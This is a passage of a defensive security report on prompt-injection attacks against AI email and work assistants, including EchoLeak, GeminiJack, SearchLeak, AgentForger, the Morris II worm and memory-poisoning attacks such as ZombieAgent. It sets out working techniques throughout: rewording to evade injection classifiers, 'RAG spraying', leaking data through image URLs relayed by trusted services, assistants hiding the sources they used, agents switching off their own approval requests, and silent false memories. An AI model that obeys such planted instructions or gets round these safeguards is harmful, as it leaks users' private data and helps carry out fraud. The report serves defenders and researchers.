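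Gibney published measurements in August 2026 in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. Gibney built an Outlook add-in that joined an email's headers (the lines giving sender, date and subject) and body into a single text, then sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, with a one-line request for a summary. The recipient could see 537 of the 1,009 characters the model received. The other 472 were hidden text that gave a different date and invoice amount, presented them as the authoritative version and told the model not to mention the change.

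Gibney decided in advance what would count as success, then generated ten summaries each of the clean and the doctored email. All ten summaries of the doctored email gave an invoice of €46,200, more than five times the real amount, and moved the date to 3 September. None of the clean email's summaries did. The doctored email's summaries also all omitted a contact's name and a deadline that appeared in every summary of the clean email. No summary mentioned the hidden notice, so the reader could not notice a contradiction without opening the email.

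The ten-out-of-ten result is weaker than it sounds because Gibney set the model's "temperature" to zero. This removes most of the randomness from its choice of words, so the ten runs are close to one run repeated ten times. The test also used one message, one model and no defences, which Gibney describes as the most vulnerable way to build such a system. It isn't evidence about how often Copilot or Gemini would make the same mistake.

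If a clerk approves the inflated invoice, the extra money goes to the supplier, so a criminal who isn't the supplier would also have to change the bank details to receive it. Gibney did not measure whether bank details were changed. An attack that changed them would amount to business email compromise, with the false instruction visible only in the summary.

### A forged thread with nothing hidden

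The August test combined hidden text with an explicit instruction, so it couldn't show whether the attack needed either. Forcepoint published a follow-up, again led by Gibney, on 28 September 2026, and *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reported it the same day. The researchers forged a second message inside the body of the first, with its own sender, recipient, date and subject lines, like an earlier message quoted in an email thread. The genuine text mentioned a supplier review on 24 August and an unpaid invoice for €8,650. The forged message changed these to 3 September and €46,200.

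The researchers tested six versions of the email, ten times each. The forged message appeared in plain view, after 30 blank lines, or in hidden text, each with and without an explicit instruction to the model. All 60 summaries contained the false amount and date, according to a Japanese account of the results by 三村 (2026), *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*.

The instruction did affect the rest of the summary. In the three versions that had one, all four of the correct facts that the researchers were tracking disappeared. With blank lines and no instruction, half of the correct information went missing. The temperature was again zero, so it is safer to count the 60 runs as six results. All six point the same way, but they come from a single mail program with no defences in place.

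Stripping out hidden text would have removed the forged message from only two of the six emails. A detector that looks for phrases addressed to an AI model might have caught the three with an explicit instruction, one of which also used hidden text. Even working perfectly, the two defences together would have missed two emails: the forged thread in plain view and the one below the blank lines. Figueroa also recommends scanning Gemini's output for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. That should help against the false password warning, but not against a summary with a wrong invoice amount, which contains none of those things.

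It is debatable whether the plain-view version is prompt injection, because the model summarised a false document and did not follow a command. A forged thread can fool a human reader too, but relying on the summary can remove a chance to catch the forgery. Someone who reads the whole email sees two amounts for the same invoice and may ask which is right, while the summary may include only one of them.

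A better defence would check quoted messages against the mail server's records. A message that arrived separately has its own record, while a forged one exists only as text that the sender typed. After the August test, Gibney recommended keeping headers and body apart when passing them to the model and checking the summary against the source. An assistant could then treat any quoted message without a matching record as the sender's unverified account of what someone else wrote. It couldn't discard such messages, because people forward real correspondence in the same form. Forcepoint's results don't show how well these measures would work, because the tested system had no such checks.

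### A fake shop built to order

In the attacks on Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT described so far, the attacker wrote the false alert in advance. In *The AI Is the Phisher*, the security company Radware describes getting Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT to write the lure themselves, using what the user had just asked for. Radware put the instructions in a shared document, or in an email that the assistant read through a connected mailbox.

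In the example, the user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The planted text contained instructions to answer with a web page suited to the request, so the assistant produced an imitation Amazon checkout and offered it to the user as a file containing the answer. The attacker had chosen the form's fields beforehand, including a password, a delivery address and credit card details. When the user opened the file and filled in the form, the page sent everything to a server that the researchers controlled. Radware argues that a question about banking would have produced a fake banking page.

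An ordinary phisher has to guess what the victim is doing, and most guesses are wrong. A fake delivery notice, for example, works best on someone expecting a parcel. Here the assistant writes the lure after receiving the user's request, so the lure fits what the user is doing with no extra work by the attacker. The page doesn't exist until then and opens from the user's own disk, so a blocklist of known phishing sites has no address to match.

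The demonstration used the user's current request to personalise the lure. A second variant aimed to steal stored personal data. When the user asked for help with a finance report, the planted text made the assistant gather details from its memory and connected services, including the user's home address, phone number and daily routine, down to when they usually visited a café and came home. The assistant put these details in a file and presented it as the answer. Opening the file sent the details to the attacker, without the user having to fill in a form. Radware suggests that an attacker could also use such details to make a lure more convincing, which is plausible because the assistant can access them in the same conversation.

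Radware reported the attack to Microsoft on 16 January 2026, and Microsoft passed the report to the product team. OpenAI received the report on 31 January and classified it as "Not Applicable". According to Bugcrowd, OpenAI did so because the report didn't show how the attack differed from other ways of persuading a victim to open a malicious file. Radware replied that in this attack the victim starts the conversation and gets the file from a system they already trust. It received no further answer. In later tests the attack no longer worked on either product.

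OpenAI's point about the last steps is reasonable. The victim has to click, open a downloaded file and, in the shopping example, enter a card number, and someone who only wanted a list of headphones may not go that far. But the comparison omits how the victim reaches those steps. Staff learn to be wary of files from strangers, whereas the assistant presents this file in answer to the user's own question.

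### Do people trust a summary more than an email?

The case for calling these attacks an amplifier depends largely on users trusting their assistant. Permiso says users trust a summary panel more than the email behind it, and Radware says people have learned to suspect unknown senders but not their own assistant. Figueroa likewise expects victims to believe the warning because Gemini produced it. None of them tested this assumption on users, and their demonstrations show only that the assistant will display the text.

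People may not be more likely to trust a false warning in a summary than in an email. A warning about a stolen password would look odd at the end of a summary of a supplier's email, and many people know that AI assistants make mistakes. However, a summary gives the reader no sender's address to check. Most of the paid developers in the test that Willison reported let a dangerous command through, but that test concerned requests for approval, not warnings in summaries. A direct test would show one group a false warning in an email and another group the same warning in a summary, then count how many in each group called the phone number in the warning.

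Trust also matters less if the assistant rarely follows the injected instruction. In the hypothetical phishing campaign above, 2.5 per cent of recipients gave away their credentials. Suppose every recipient asks for a summary and the assistant adds the false warning half the time. The warning then catches more people than the ordinary lure if over 5 per cent of those who see it act on it. If the assistant adds the warning only 2 per cent of the time, it can't catch more people than the ordinary lure, even if everyone who sees it acts on it. The attacker may still gain from the warning, since an email can carry both lures, or omit the visible one to get past filters more often.

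0DIN rated the Gemini attack a moderate risk because it "still needs user interaction", which is a fair reply to the more alarming accounts of such attacks. A false warning works only if someone acts on it, so anything that stops people from acting on false messages can still help, though some of the usual advice needs adjusting. Checking the sender's address is useless if the summary doesn't show the attacker as a sender. IC3's advice to confirm changed bank details through a second channel still works if the clerk takes the phone number from the company's own records, because a number in the summary may be the fraudster's.

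The reply is weaker for attacks that also steal data. In Permiso's Teams test, one click could have been enough to send private messages to the attacker. In Radware's second variant, the user only had to open what looked like the answer to a question. Both attacks still required the user to make a mistake, but a much smaller one than typing a password into a stranger's website.

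## EchoLeak: one email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak. To exploit it, an attacker sends the user an email. When the user later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, displaying the answer sends private data to the attacker's server. Unlike a false warning in a summary, this attack works even if the user doesn't act on what Copilot says.

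Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) on its own servers in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that the flaw was rated critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and that customers did not need to do anything.

Aim Labs' report, by Itay Ravia, is the main evidence for how the attack worked. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study from George Washington University, matches each step to the defence it got past. Reddy and Gujral worked from published material and did not reproduce the attack.

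Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit an assistant's memory, wrongly describes EchoLeak as an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration". The only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations.

### Getting the email in front of the model

The attacker first had to get an email into the victim's inbox, and could send it from any address. The email contained only text, so a malware scanner would have found nothing. A strict spam filter might have stopped it, but few companies can refuse all mail from strangers.

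The next obstacle was a classifier, a program Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions and keep them away from Copilot's model. Aim Labs got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the person receiving the email, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Business mail is full of such requests, so the classifier could not block them all. Ravia adds that developers have few real examples of injections to train such classifiers on. A better classifier might have caught this email, but the attacker could then have tried another wording.

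Copilot also had to retrieve the email when the user asked about something else. Many assistants search by meaning. They cut documents into passages and convert each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. They then fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the user's question. Ravia assumes for simplicity that Copilot works this way, in which case an email about one subject would come up only when the user asked about that subject.

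Aim Labs dealt with this by writing a long email that covered many subjects employees ask about and repeated the instruction under each one. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the term for answering from retrieved documents. The researchers had also considered disguising copies of the same passage with odd characters. On one of OpenAI's embedding models, this could reduce the similarity between a passage and its altered copy to 0.7, lower than the score for two unrelated subjects. But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, and the simpler method was enough. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, although Ravia doesn't say how often.

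In the invented phishing campaign described earlier, assistants retrieve the malicious email half the time. If spraying raised this to 90 per cent, the assistant route would produce 81*q* victims instead of 45*q*. It would then match the 15 victims of ordinary phishing at an obey rate of about 19 per cent, instead of 33.

Copilot's permission check could not prevent this step, because users are allowed to open their own mail. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside email out of answers about internal matters unless the user asks for it. That would have stopped this attack, but an answer about a customer's project, for example, might then leave out the customer's latest email.

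### Choosing what to steal

The model now had the attacker's email and the user's private data in the same input. The email contained a request for the most sensitive information available. Copilot selected that information, so the attacker didn't need to know what the user had.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which an instruction from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another example of the confused deputy problem. Labelling the email as outside text might have stopped the attack, but models do not follow such labels reliably.

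The attacker could steal only what was in the model's input at that moment, not the whole mailbox. That input included the conversation so far, the files and messages Copilot had retrieved for the user's question, and some preloaded details, such as the names of the user and the organisation. A question about a planned acquisition would therefore expose far more than one about office parking.

Copilot normally lists the sources of an answer, which could have shown the user that a stranger's email was involved. The email also contained a request that its "recipient" not mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it off the list. Reddy and Gujral think the user would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

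### Getting the data out

Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation for adding links, images and other formatting to plain text. Aim Labs' first version of the attack put the stolen data into the address of a link, and the user would have had to click the link for the data to leak.

Microsoft had anticipated this and used a filter to remove links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. But Markdown has several ways to write the same link, and the filter missed some of them, while the software that displayed the answer recognized them all. A filter that ran after that software had interpreted the Markdown could have checked the finished link, however the model had written it.

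The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which got past the filter in the same way. A browser loads images automatically, so the user no longer had to click.

The attack also had to get past Copilot's content security policy, a list sent with the web page of the addresses from which the browser may load images and other material. The list consisted largely of Microsoft's own services, so the browser refused to contact the attacker's server. The researchers searched the list for a service that would pass a request on and found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. It worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

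Microsoft Teams had a similar service without that condition. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data. The policy worked as designed, but a browser can check only its own requests, not those the receiving server makes afterward. Microsoft could have stopped the leak at this point by removing that service from the list or by limiting the addresses it would fetch.

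### Which defence would have been enough?

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences and expect four to prevent the zero-click leak: a list of approved web addresses, a stricter content security policy, an image server that fetches only addresses with a valid signature, and human approval before the assistant uses outside content. They expect labelling outside text and monitoring outgoing data to fail.

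The table contains reasoned predictions, not test results. One sentence in the paper refers to "our tests", but its limitations section says that the researchers ran no experiments. According to the table, excluding outside email when Copilot answers internal questions would not prevent the leak, but the text says EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses such email. The text is more convincing, since a model can't follow an instruction it never receives. However, this protection wouldn't help when a user asks for an inbox summary, because outside email is part of what they want summarized.

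Blocking the routes by which data can leave works even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Microsoft's July 2025 account of its defences lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods", meaning fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgement. Such rules cover only methods that someone has already found. Nobody outside Microsoft seems to have known about the Teams route until Aim Labs searched the list for one.

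Companies also disagree about which leaks need fixing. Checkmarx, a software security company, demonstrated a leak through images in Microsoft Copilot Chat. It says Microsoft did not commit to fixing the leak because Microsoft did not consider it a vulnerability.

### Compared with an ordinary phishing email

EchoLeak required no click, attachment, fake login page or stolen password. Staff training could not have helped, because the victim did not have to do anything suspicious. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting could have prevented it either.

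The user still had to ask Copilot something. Nassi and colleagues would call this a "1/2-click" attack, and it is less likely to succeed against an employee who rarely uses the assistant. The attacker also got less than a stolen password would provide, because EchoLeak yielded only a selection of the data in Copilot's context, and Copilot could not send email on its own at the time.

EchoLeak was also much easier to fix than phishing. Microsoft changed its servers and protected every customer at once, including those who had never heard of the problem. No company can do that for phishing, because convincing messages will always fool some people.

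Aim Labs calls EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability of its kind, and Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. On the day of publication, Willison (2025) described it as "an extended variant" of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Willison is right about how the data got out, since stealing data through the address of a link or image was an old technique. Aim Labs added a way to start the attack with an unsolicited email and get past several defences in a widely used product. In many earlier demonstrations, the user had to point the assistant at the malicious document.

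### Other leaks that needed no click

Noma Labs reported a similar flaw, GeminiJack, to Google in June 2025. It affected Gemini Enterprise (Google's assistant for companies) and a related search product. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains that the attacker planted instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. When an employee ran a routine search that retrieved the planted text, Gemini ran that search and another chosen by the attacker, such as one for emails from the sales department. Gemini then put the results into the address of an image, and the browser sent them to the attacker.

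GeminiJack was potentially more damaging than EchoLeak because the attacker could choose what to search for, whereas EchoLeak took data that Copilot had already retrieved. Google fixed the problem by November 2025, but Noma's head of research told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details of the fix.

Checkmarx quotes Google as saying that Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, which made the EchoLeak method "not applicable to Gemini". However, GeminiJack used such an image. Both accounts can be true if Google protected the Gemini assistant but not Gemini Enterprise. Either way, customers could not tell from the Gemini name whether they had this protection.

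Superhuman, a mail program with a built-in assistant, had a version of the flaw in December 2025. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a test in which the user asked for a summary of recent mail. One unopened email contained instructions hidden in white text, though visible text would have worked too. The assistant put the contents of other emails into the address of an image, and the browser sent them out when it requested the image. One answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. Another leaked several in full, including financial, legal and medical information.

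Superhuman also had a content security policy, but it allowed images from docs.google.com, which Willison (2026) identifies as the root cause. Google hosts its online forms there, and a form can accept an answer contained in a web address. The researchers made a form, and the user's browser filled it in with the stolen emails while trying to load a picture. Google's server then stored the data where the attacker could read it, whereas in EchoLeak a Microsoft server passed the data on to the attacker.

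PromptArmor found a second way to leak data that didn't use images, so even a perfect image filter wouldn't have stopped it. Superhuman's assistant could open web pages to answer questions, and an injection could make it open an address containing the user's mail. Superhuman received the report on a Friday night, disabled the affected features the following Monday, and deployed its first patch the next day. Fixes for other parts of its products and for later findings took until 11 January 2026.

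PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, published four months after its report on Superhuman, describes the same trick in Codex, a coding assistant that OpenAI had extended to everyday work such as sorting mail. The user asked Codex to review some emails, one of which contained instructions. Codex followed them and sent the other emails to the researchers' Google form through an image. OpenAI has since fixed this. The Superhuman report had already shown that route, so the designers of Codex evidently either had not read it or had not applied it to their own product.

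### Phishing links that carry the instruction

Some assistants accept a question as part of a web address, so a website can offer a link that opens the assistant with the question already filled in. An attacker can also write the question and send the link to someone else.

*Reprompt*, published by the security company Varonis in January 2026, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. When the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real website, Copilot opened in the victim's account and immediately carried out the instructions in the link, without the victim having to type anything.

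Copilot's safeguard against putting personal data into web requests checked only the first request. The researchers told Copilot to do everything twice, and the second request went through with the data intact. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, so that each answer led to another question about the victim's location, plans or past conversations. Closing the Copilot tab did not stop the theft. Microsoft patched the flaw, which did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

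Five months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reported a similar attack on the business product. The attack again began with a click on a genuine Microsoft link, this time to Copilot's search page for company data. Instructions in the link made Copilot search the victim's mail and put what it found into the address of an image.

Microsoft had a defence that turned any such image into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. Copilot displays an answer as it writes it, so the browser had already requested the image and sent the data by the time the defence ran. The content security policy failed for much the same reason as in EchoLeak. It allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's image search would fetch a picture from any address it was given, including the attacker's.

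In the demonstration, the attack stole an email's subject line. This matters because some services put one-time security codes in the subject, and a criminal who already has the victim's password may need only the code to get into the account.

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) is a separate flaw, sometimes confused with EchoLeak, that requires the victim to click. Microsoft called it critical, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives severity scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, both well below EchoLeak's 9.3. The scoring system gives a lower score to a flaw that requires the victim to do something.

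Varonis says Reprompt, SearchLeak and a third Copilot flaw all rely on one click on a legitimate-looking link. It reported the third flaw to Microsoft in December 2025. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) says Microsoft released the patches on 18 August 2026, more than eight months later. Varonis saw no evidence that criminals had used this flaw.

In these attacks, the phishing email still has to get the victim to click a link, but the link leads to the assistant instead of a fake login page. The victim therefore has no chance to notice a strange web address and decline to type a password. Filters that look for suspicious domains are also less likely to flag the link, since it leads to Microsoft.

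In the invented campaign, 30 of the 1,000 recipients clicked and 15 gave away their credentials on the fake login page. A link to the vulnerable assistant would compromise all 30 if they all used the assistant and the instruction always worked. If only 30 per cent used it, the link would compromise 9, fewer than the fake login page did. The method therefore works better against a company known to use the product than against a random list of addresses.

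It also makes one defence less useful, labelling outside content as data, which can't help when the attacker's words arrive in the user's own input box. The simplest remedy is to let a link fill in the question but wait for the user to press Enter before sending it. Some people would press Enter without reading the question, but they would at least have a chance to reject it.

### An agent built by a phishing link

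In July 2026, the security company Zenity published details of AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's builder for "workspace agents", assistants that companies can set up to do recurring tasks. AgentForger is more like Reprompt and SearchLeak than EchoLeak, because the attack begins with a phishing link that contains the instruction. EchoLeak started from an email that the victim never had to open.

According to Zenity Labs, the victim had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to the builder and have already connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack. After the click, the builder followed the attacker's instructions to create an agent, connect it to those services and turn off the approval requests normally required before sensitive actions. It then scheduled the agent to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked the victim's inbox for new instructions from the attacker.

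EchoLeak and SearchLeak could only read data and send it out, but this agent could also take actions such as sending messages as the victim. In tests that Zenity Labs described in a second report, it mapped the company's staff and projects, found passwords in Slack messages and emailed the results to the researchers. It also used the victim's Teams account to send colleagues a link to a fake login page, and the researchers tested a request to approve a $242,500 payment. A criminal could do all this with a stolen password, but in these tests the victim did not give one away.

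Zenity compares the flaw to cross-site request forgery, an old attack that web developers know how to prevent. In that attack, a malicious link makes a logged-in user's browser do something the user did not intend, such as changing an account setting. The more unusual mistake was letting the instructions that created the agent also turn off its approval requests. An approval step offers little protection if the program it is meant to restrain can remove it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June, four days after receiving the report.

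| Flaw | Product | Click on a link needed? | How the instruction arrived | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | No | Email | Image, relayed by Microsoft Teams |
| GeminiJack | Gemini Enterprise | No | Email, invitation or shared document | Image |
| Superhuman | Superhuman's mail assistant | No | Email | Image, sent to a Google form; also web requests |
| Codex | OpenAI's Codex | No | Email | Image, sent to a Google form |
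| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Yes | Link | Web requests made by Copilot |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot search | Yes | Link | Image, relayed by Bing |
| AgentForger | ChatGPT's agent builder | Yes | Link, then emails | Email |

In the four cases without a click, the user still had to make a routine request.

### What the repeated discoveries prove

Researchers got private data out of assistants made by Microsoft, Google, Superhuman and OpenAI, so EchoLeak is unlikely to have been just one company's careless error. Each product had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

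The attacks are especially alike in how data got out. Teams, Bing and Google Forms were all trusted addresses that would accept data and make it available to a stranger. Microsoft fixed the leak through Teams in 2025, and Varonis found a similar one through Bing a year later. A developer who approves an address because a respectable company owns it has not checked what the address will do with a request. This is hard to check because large companies run so many services, and a harmless service may gain a new feature after it is approved.

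The cases are much weaker evidence of how likely an attack is to succeed. A researcher needs only one working demonstration, can try as many wordings as it takes, and has no reason to publish the ones that failed. None of these reports gives the rate at which assistants obeyed the injected instructions. The growing list of discoveries also doesn't show that assistants are becoming less safe, because more researchers are looking and there are more products to test. Several of the companies that found these flaws also sell protection against them, which gives them a reason to look hard and to describe the results dramatically.

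There is also no evidence in these cases that a criminal stole anyone's mail. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the attacks were designed to leave victims little to notice. A company might discover that someone had stolen a document without ever learning that its assistant had sent it. The vendors can check more easily because the requests pass through their servers, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what the vendors report.

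The time between discovery and repair roughly indicates how long criminals had to exploit each flaw. Superhuman and OpenAI's agent team acted within days. EchoLeak took about four months to fix, GeminiJack about five and CoSnitch more than eight. During those months, anyone else who found the attack could have used it, and users had no way of knowing they were exposed.

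## Instructions that stay in memory and spread between mailboxes

EchoLeak could leak data only when Copilot happened to retrieve the attacker's email, and the attack did not spread beyond the user who received it. An attacker would gain more from an instruction that lasted beyond the conversation or spread to other people's mailboxes. Researchers have planted lasting instructions in ChatGPT itself, but they have made email worms spread only in simulations.

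### A worm made of text

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Some worms need help from people, such as ILOVEYOU, which arrived by email in 2000 and ran when the recipient opened an attachment. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presents Morris II, a worm that consists only of text for AI assistants. It is named after the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988.

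Greshake and colleagues had tried something simpler the year before. Their test assistant read a mock email containing an instruction to send the same email to every contact, and it prepared a copy for each of three invented people. The main version of Morris II doesn't need the assistant to choose recipients, because it spreads when the user writes to someone.

The malicious email contains a passage that does three things. It tries to make the model follow what comes next, it tells the model to repeat the whole passage in its answer, and it sets a further task, such as listing private details from other emails. If *w* is the passage and *G* is the model, the worm needs this to happen:

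*G*(retrieved emails, including *w*) → normal reply + *w* + private details

Because the output contains *w* again, the next assistant that reads it receives the same instructions.

Suppose the attacker emails Anna, whose assistant stores the message with the rest of her mail. Later Ben writes to Anna, and she asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant retrieves the malicious email as background, and the draft contains an answer to Ben, a passage copied from the malicious email, and some private details from Anna's other mail. If Anna sends it, Ben's assistant stores the passage too.

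The private details go to Ben, not to the attacker, because the model influences only the text of the reply and the mail program sets the recipient. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim of this version as embarrassing people. They also tried having the assistant add a phishing link to each reply, which a criminal would probably prefer. Ben would then receive the link from someone he knows, in answer to his own email.

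The researchers call the worm zero-click, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the application must still store, retrieve and process the email automatically. Someone also has to send the draft, unless the assistant sends mail on its own.

### How far Morris II got

The first tests ran OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro on 50 real emails from one researcher's academic account. They showed a trade-off for the attacker. When the assistant retrieved only 5 to 10 emails for each reply, it picked up the malicious one at most 10 per cent of the time, but then always copied it. When it retrieved 35 or more, it usually picked up the malicious email, but Gemini copied the passage and added private details at most 30 per cent of the time. The worm worked best on Gemini when the assistant retrieved 20 to 30 emails, where the paper estimates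 one infected reply for every two to five emails received. The tests used only 25 incoming emails per setting, so these figures are rough.

Another version put the instructions in a picture. The assistant, built on the image-reading model LLaVA, processed the picture automatically and used the model's output to decide what to do with the email. This version could forward itself at once, without waiting for retrieval.

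In a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues used a larger set of 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, whose mail researchers often use as test data. They added the worm to each employee's mailbox and had a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write replies and expand drafts. When 20 emails were retrieved for each output, about one output in five contained both the copied passage and at least one private item.

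That rate was partly due to how the email began. The researchers opened it with the first paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Enron so that it resembled the employees' own mail. In a separate test, where the assistant retrieved 70 per cent of the mailbox, it retrieved this email 77 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for one that opened with a generic greeting. As with spear phishing, attackers do better when they know who the victims are.

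The researchers also passed the worm through chains of 20 mailboxes, assuming that each assistant retrieved it. The model kept copying the passage and adding private details more than 90 per cent of the time until the eleventh mailbox. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80 per cent, depending on how many other emails the model received. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to 100 per cent throughout. The stolen data was less reliable. Even with only 10 emails to read, about a quarter of the email addresses Gemini listed did not appear in any of them.

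Cohen and colleagues wrote their own mail assistant and deliberately kept the worm away from real products, so their results don't show whether it would have got past a commercial assistant's filters. They also acknowledge that the user can see the copied passage and the private details in the draft. Invisible characters could hide the passage, but not the private details below it. A user who read the draft before sending it would have a good chance of stopping the worm.

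### Text that waits and text that is remembered

Morris II and EchoLeak both rely on text that sits in the mailbox until the assistant retrieves it. Brodt and colleagues distinguish this from persistence that doesn't depend on retrieval, where the attacker gets an instruction saved in the assistant's long-term memory, the notes it keeps about the user. Deleting the malicious email doesn't remove the instruction from those notes.

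OpenAI introduced such a memory for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to most users that September. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) describes SpAIware, an attack by Johann Rehberger that planted an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the app could send the attacker everything the user typed and ChatGPT answered, including in new chats.

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* recounts how Rehberger told OpenAI in May 2024 that a prompt injection could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report because it considered this a matter of model safety, not security. In June, Rehberger demonstrated the continuing data theft to OpenAI, which released a fix in September. TechSpot called the fix partial. It stopped ChatGPT from sending data out through images, but Candid.Technology reported that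 web pages and untrusted documents could still write to the memory.

By January 2026, when Radware published *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI had added more protection. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service such as Gmail, it could not use its memory in the same chat, so an email could not write to memory directly. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open Gmail.

The attack began when the user shared a file with ChatGPT. Instructions in the file made ChatGPT save two rules to memory. Whenever the user sent a message, it was to read a particular email from the attacker and follow the instructions there. It was also to remember any sensitive information the user mentioned. The attacker could presumably change the instructions later by sending another email. ChatGPT then leaked data by opening ready-made links that each stood for one character, much as Claude did in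 Ayush Paul's later test. Radware also changed the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

Radware also demonstrated a way to spread the attack, called ZombieAgent. A malicious email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which mailed the same email to each address. Brodt and colleagues list ZombieAgent as self-replicating, but by Radware's account the server made the copies. Because the server sends the new emails, the attacker can choose whom to target next, the emails don't come from the victim's account, and the spread ends if someone shuts down the server.

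OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025, almost three months after Radware's first report. Radware reports a success rate of 100 per cent for one variation, but doesn't say how many times it tried it.

### A false memory delivered by email

ZombieAgent needed the user to share a file before it could write to memory. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email could write to the memory of personal agents such as OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs continuously, can check its owner's mail on a schedule and keeps its memory in files.

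In each test, the researchers placed one malicious email among harmless ones on a real mail server. The email was meant to plant a false memory in the agent about money, health, computer security or another everyday matter. The researchers then started a new session and asked a question to which the false memory was relevant. The attack succeeded only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it at the time and acted on it later. A criminal attempting invoice fraud might plant a false memory that a supplier had changed its bank account.

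The attacker got one attempt and no feedback. To prepare, the researchers trained a small language model to write the emails and had it practise on an imitation agent. They used 52 of the 108 cases for training and the other 56 for the test. The table gives the percentage of complete successes and, for comparison, includes the results of a plain request to save the memory silently.

| Model | Trained email, agent checks mail on its own | Trained email, user asks about mail | Plain request, agent checks mail on its own |
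|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4 | 48.2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4 | 71.4 | 25.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1 | 76.8 | 78.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6 | 21.4 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0 | 42.9 | 5.4 |

All five hand-written attacks in the study failed completely on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, so a company that tested only familiar tricks would have concluded that its agent was safe. The attack worked better when the agent checked the mail by itself, because the user then saw little or nothing of what the agent did. MiniMax scored low in the middle column because of a fault, its tendency to show its reasoning to the user, which gave the attack away.

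These rates probably overstate the danger of an arbitrary false memory. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 cases and kept only those in which a false memory, inserted directly, changed the behaviour of OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4. The tests also began with the email already in the inbox, so no spam filter could have stopped it. The researchers used invented users on isolated systems and did not examine whether a false memory could spread to other agents.

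Existing defences did poorly. A detector that inspected each incoming email missed about 92 per cent of the malicious ones. A simpler measure, having the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done, worked better. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded completely from 75 per cent to under 2 per cent. The agent still saved the false memory in two thirds of the tests, but it now usually disclosed this in its report. The user would have to notice and delete the memory, so the measure doesn't help when the agent works unattended.

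### Instructions that agents pass to each other

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL, examines instructions that both persist and spread among agents that message each other. The study did not involve email, but it raises the same question of whether one assistant can persuade the next to save an instruction and pass it on.

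In the main test of spread, each agent worked on its own isolated system, and after every session the researchers wiped its conversation but kept its files. One of these, called the "soul" file in OpenClaw and in this test, holds the agent's character and goals. The software adds it to the agent's standing instructions each time the agent starts. The researchers planted a text in the first agent's soul file and connected that agent to a fresh one. If the fresh agent saved the text in a form likely to spread further, they connected that agent to new ones.

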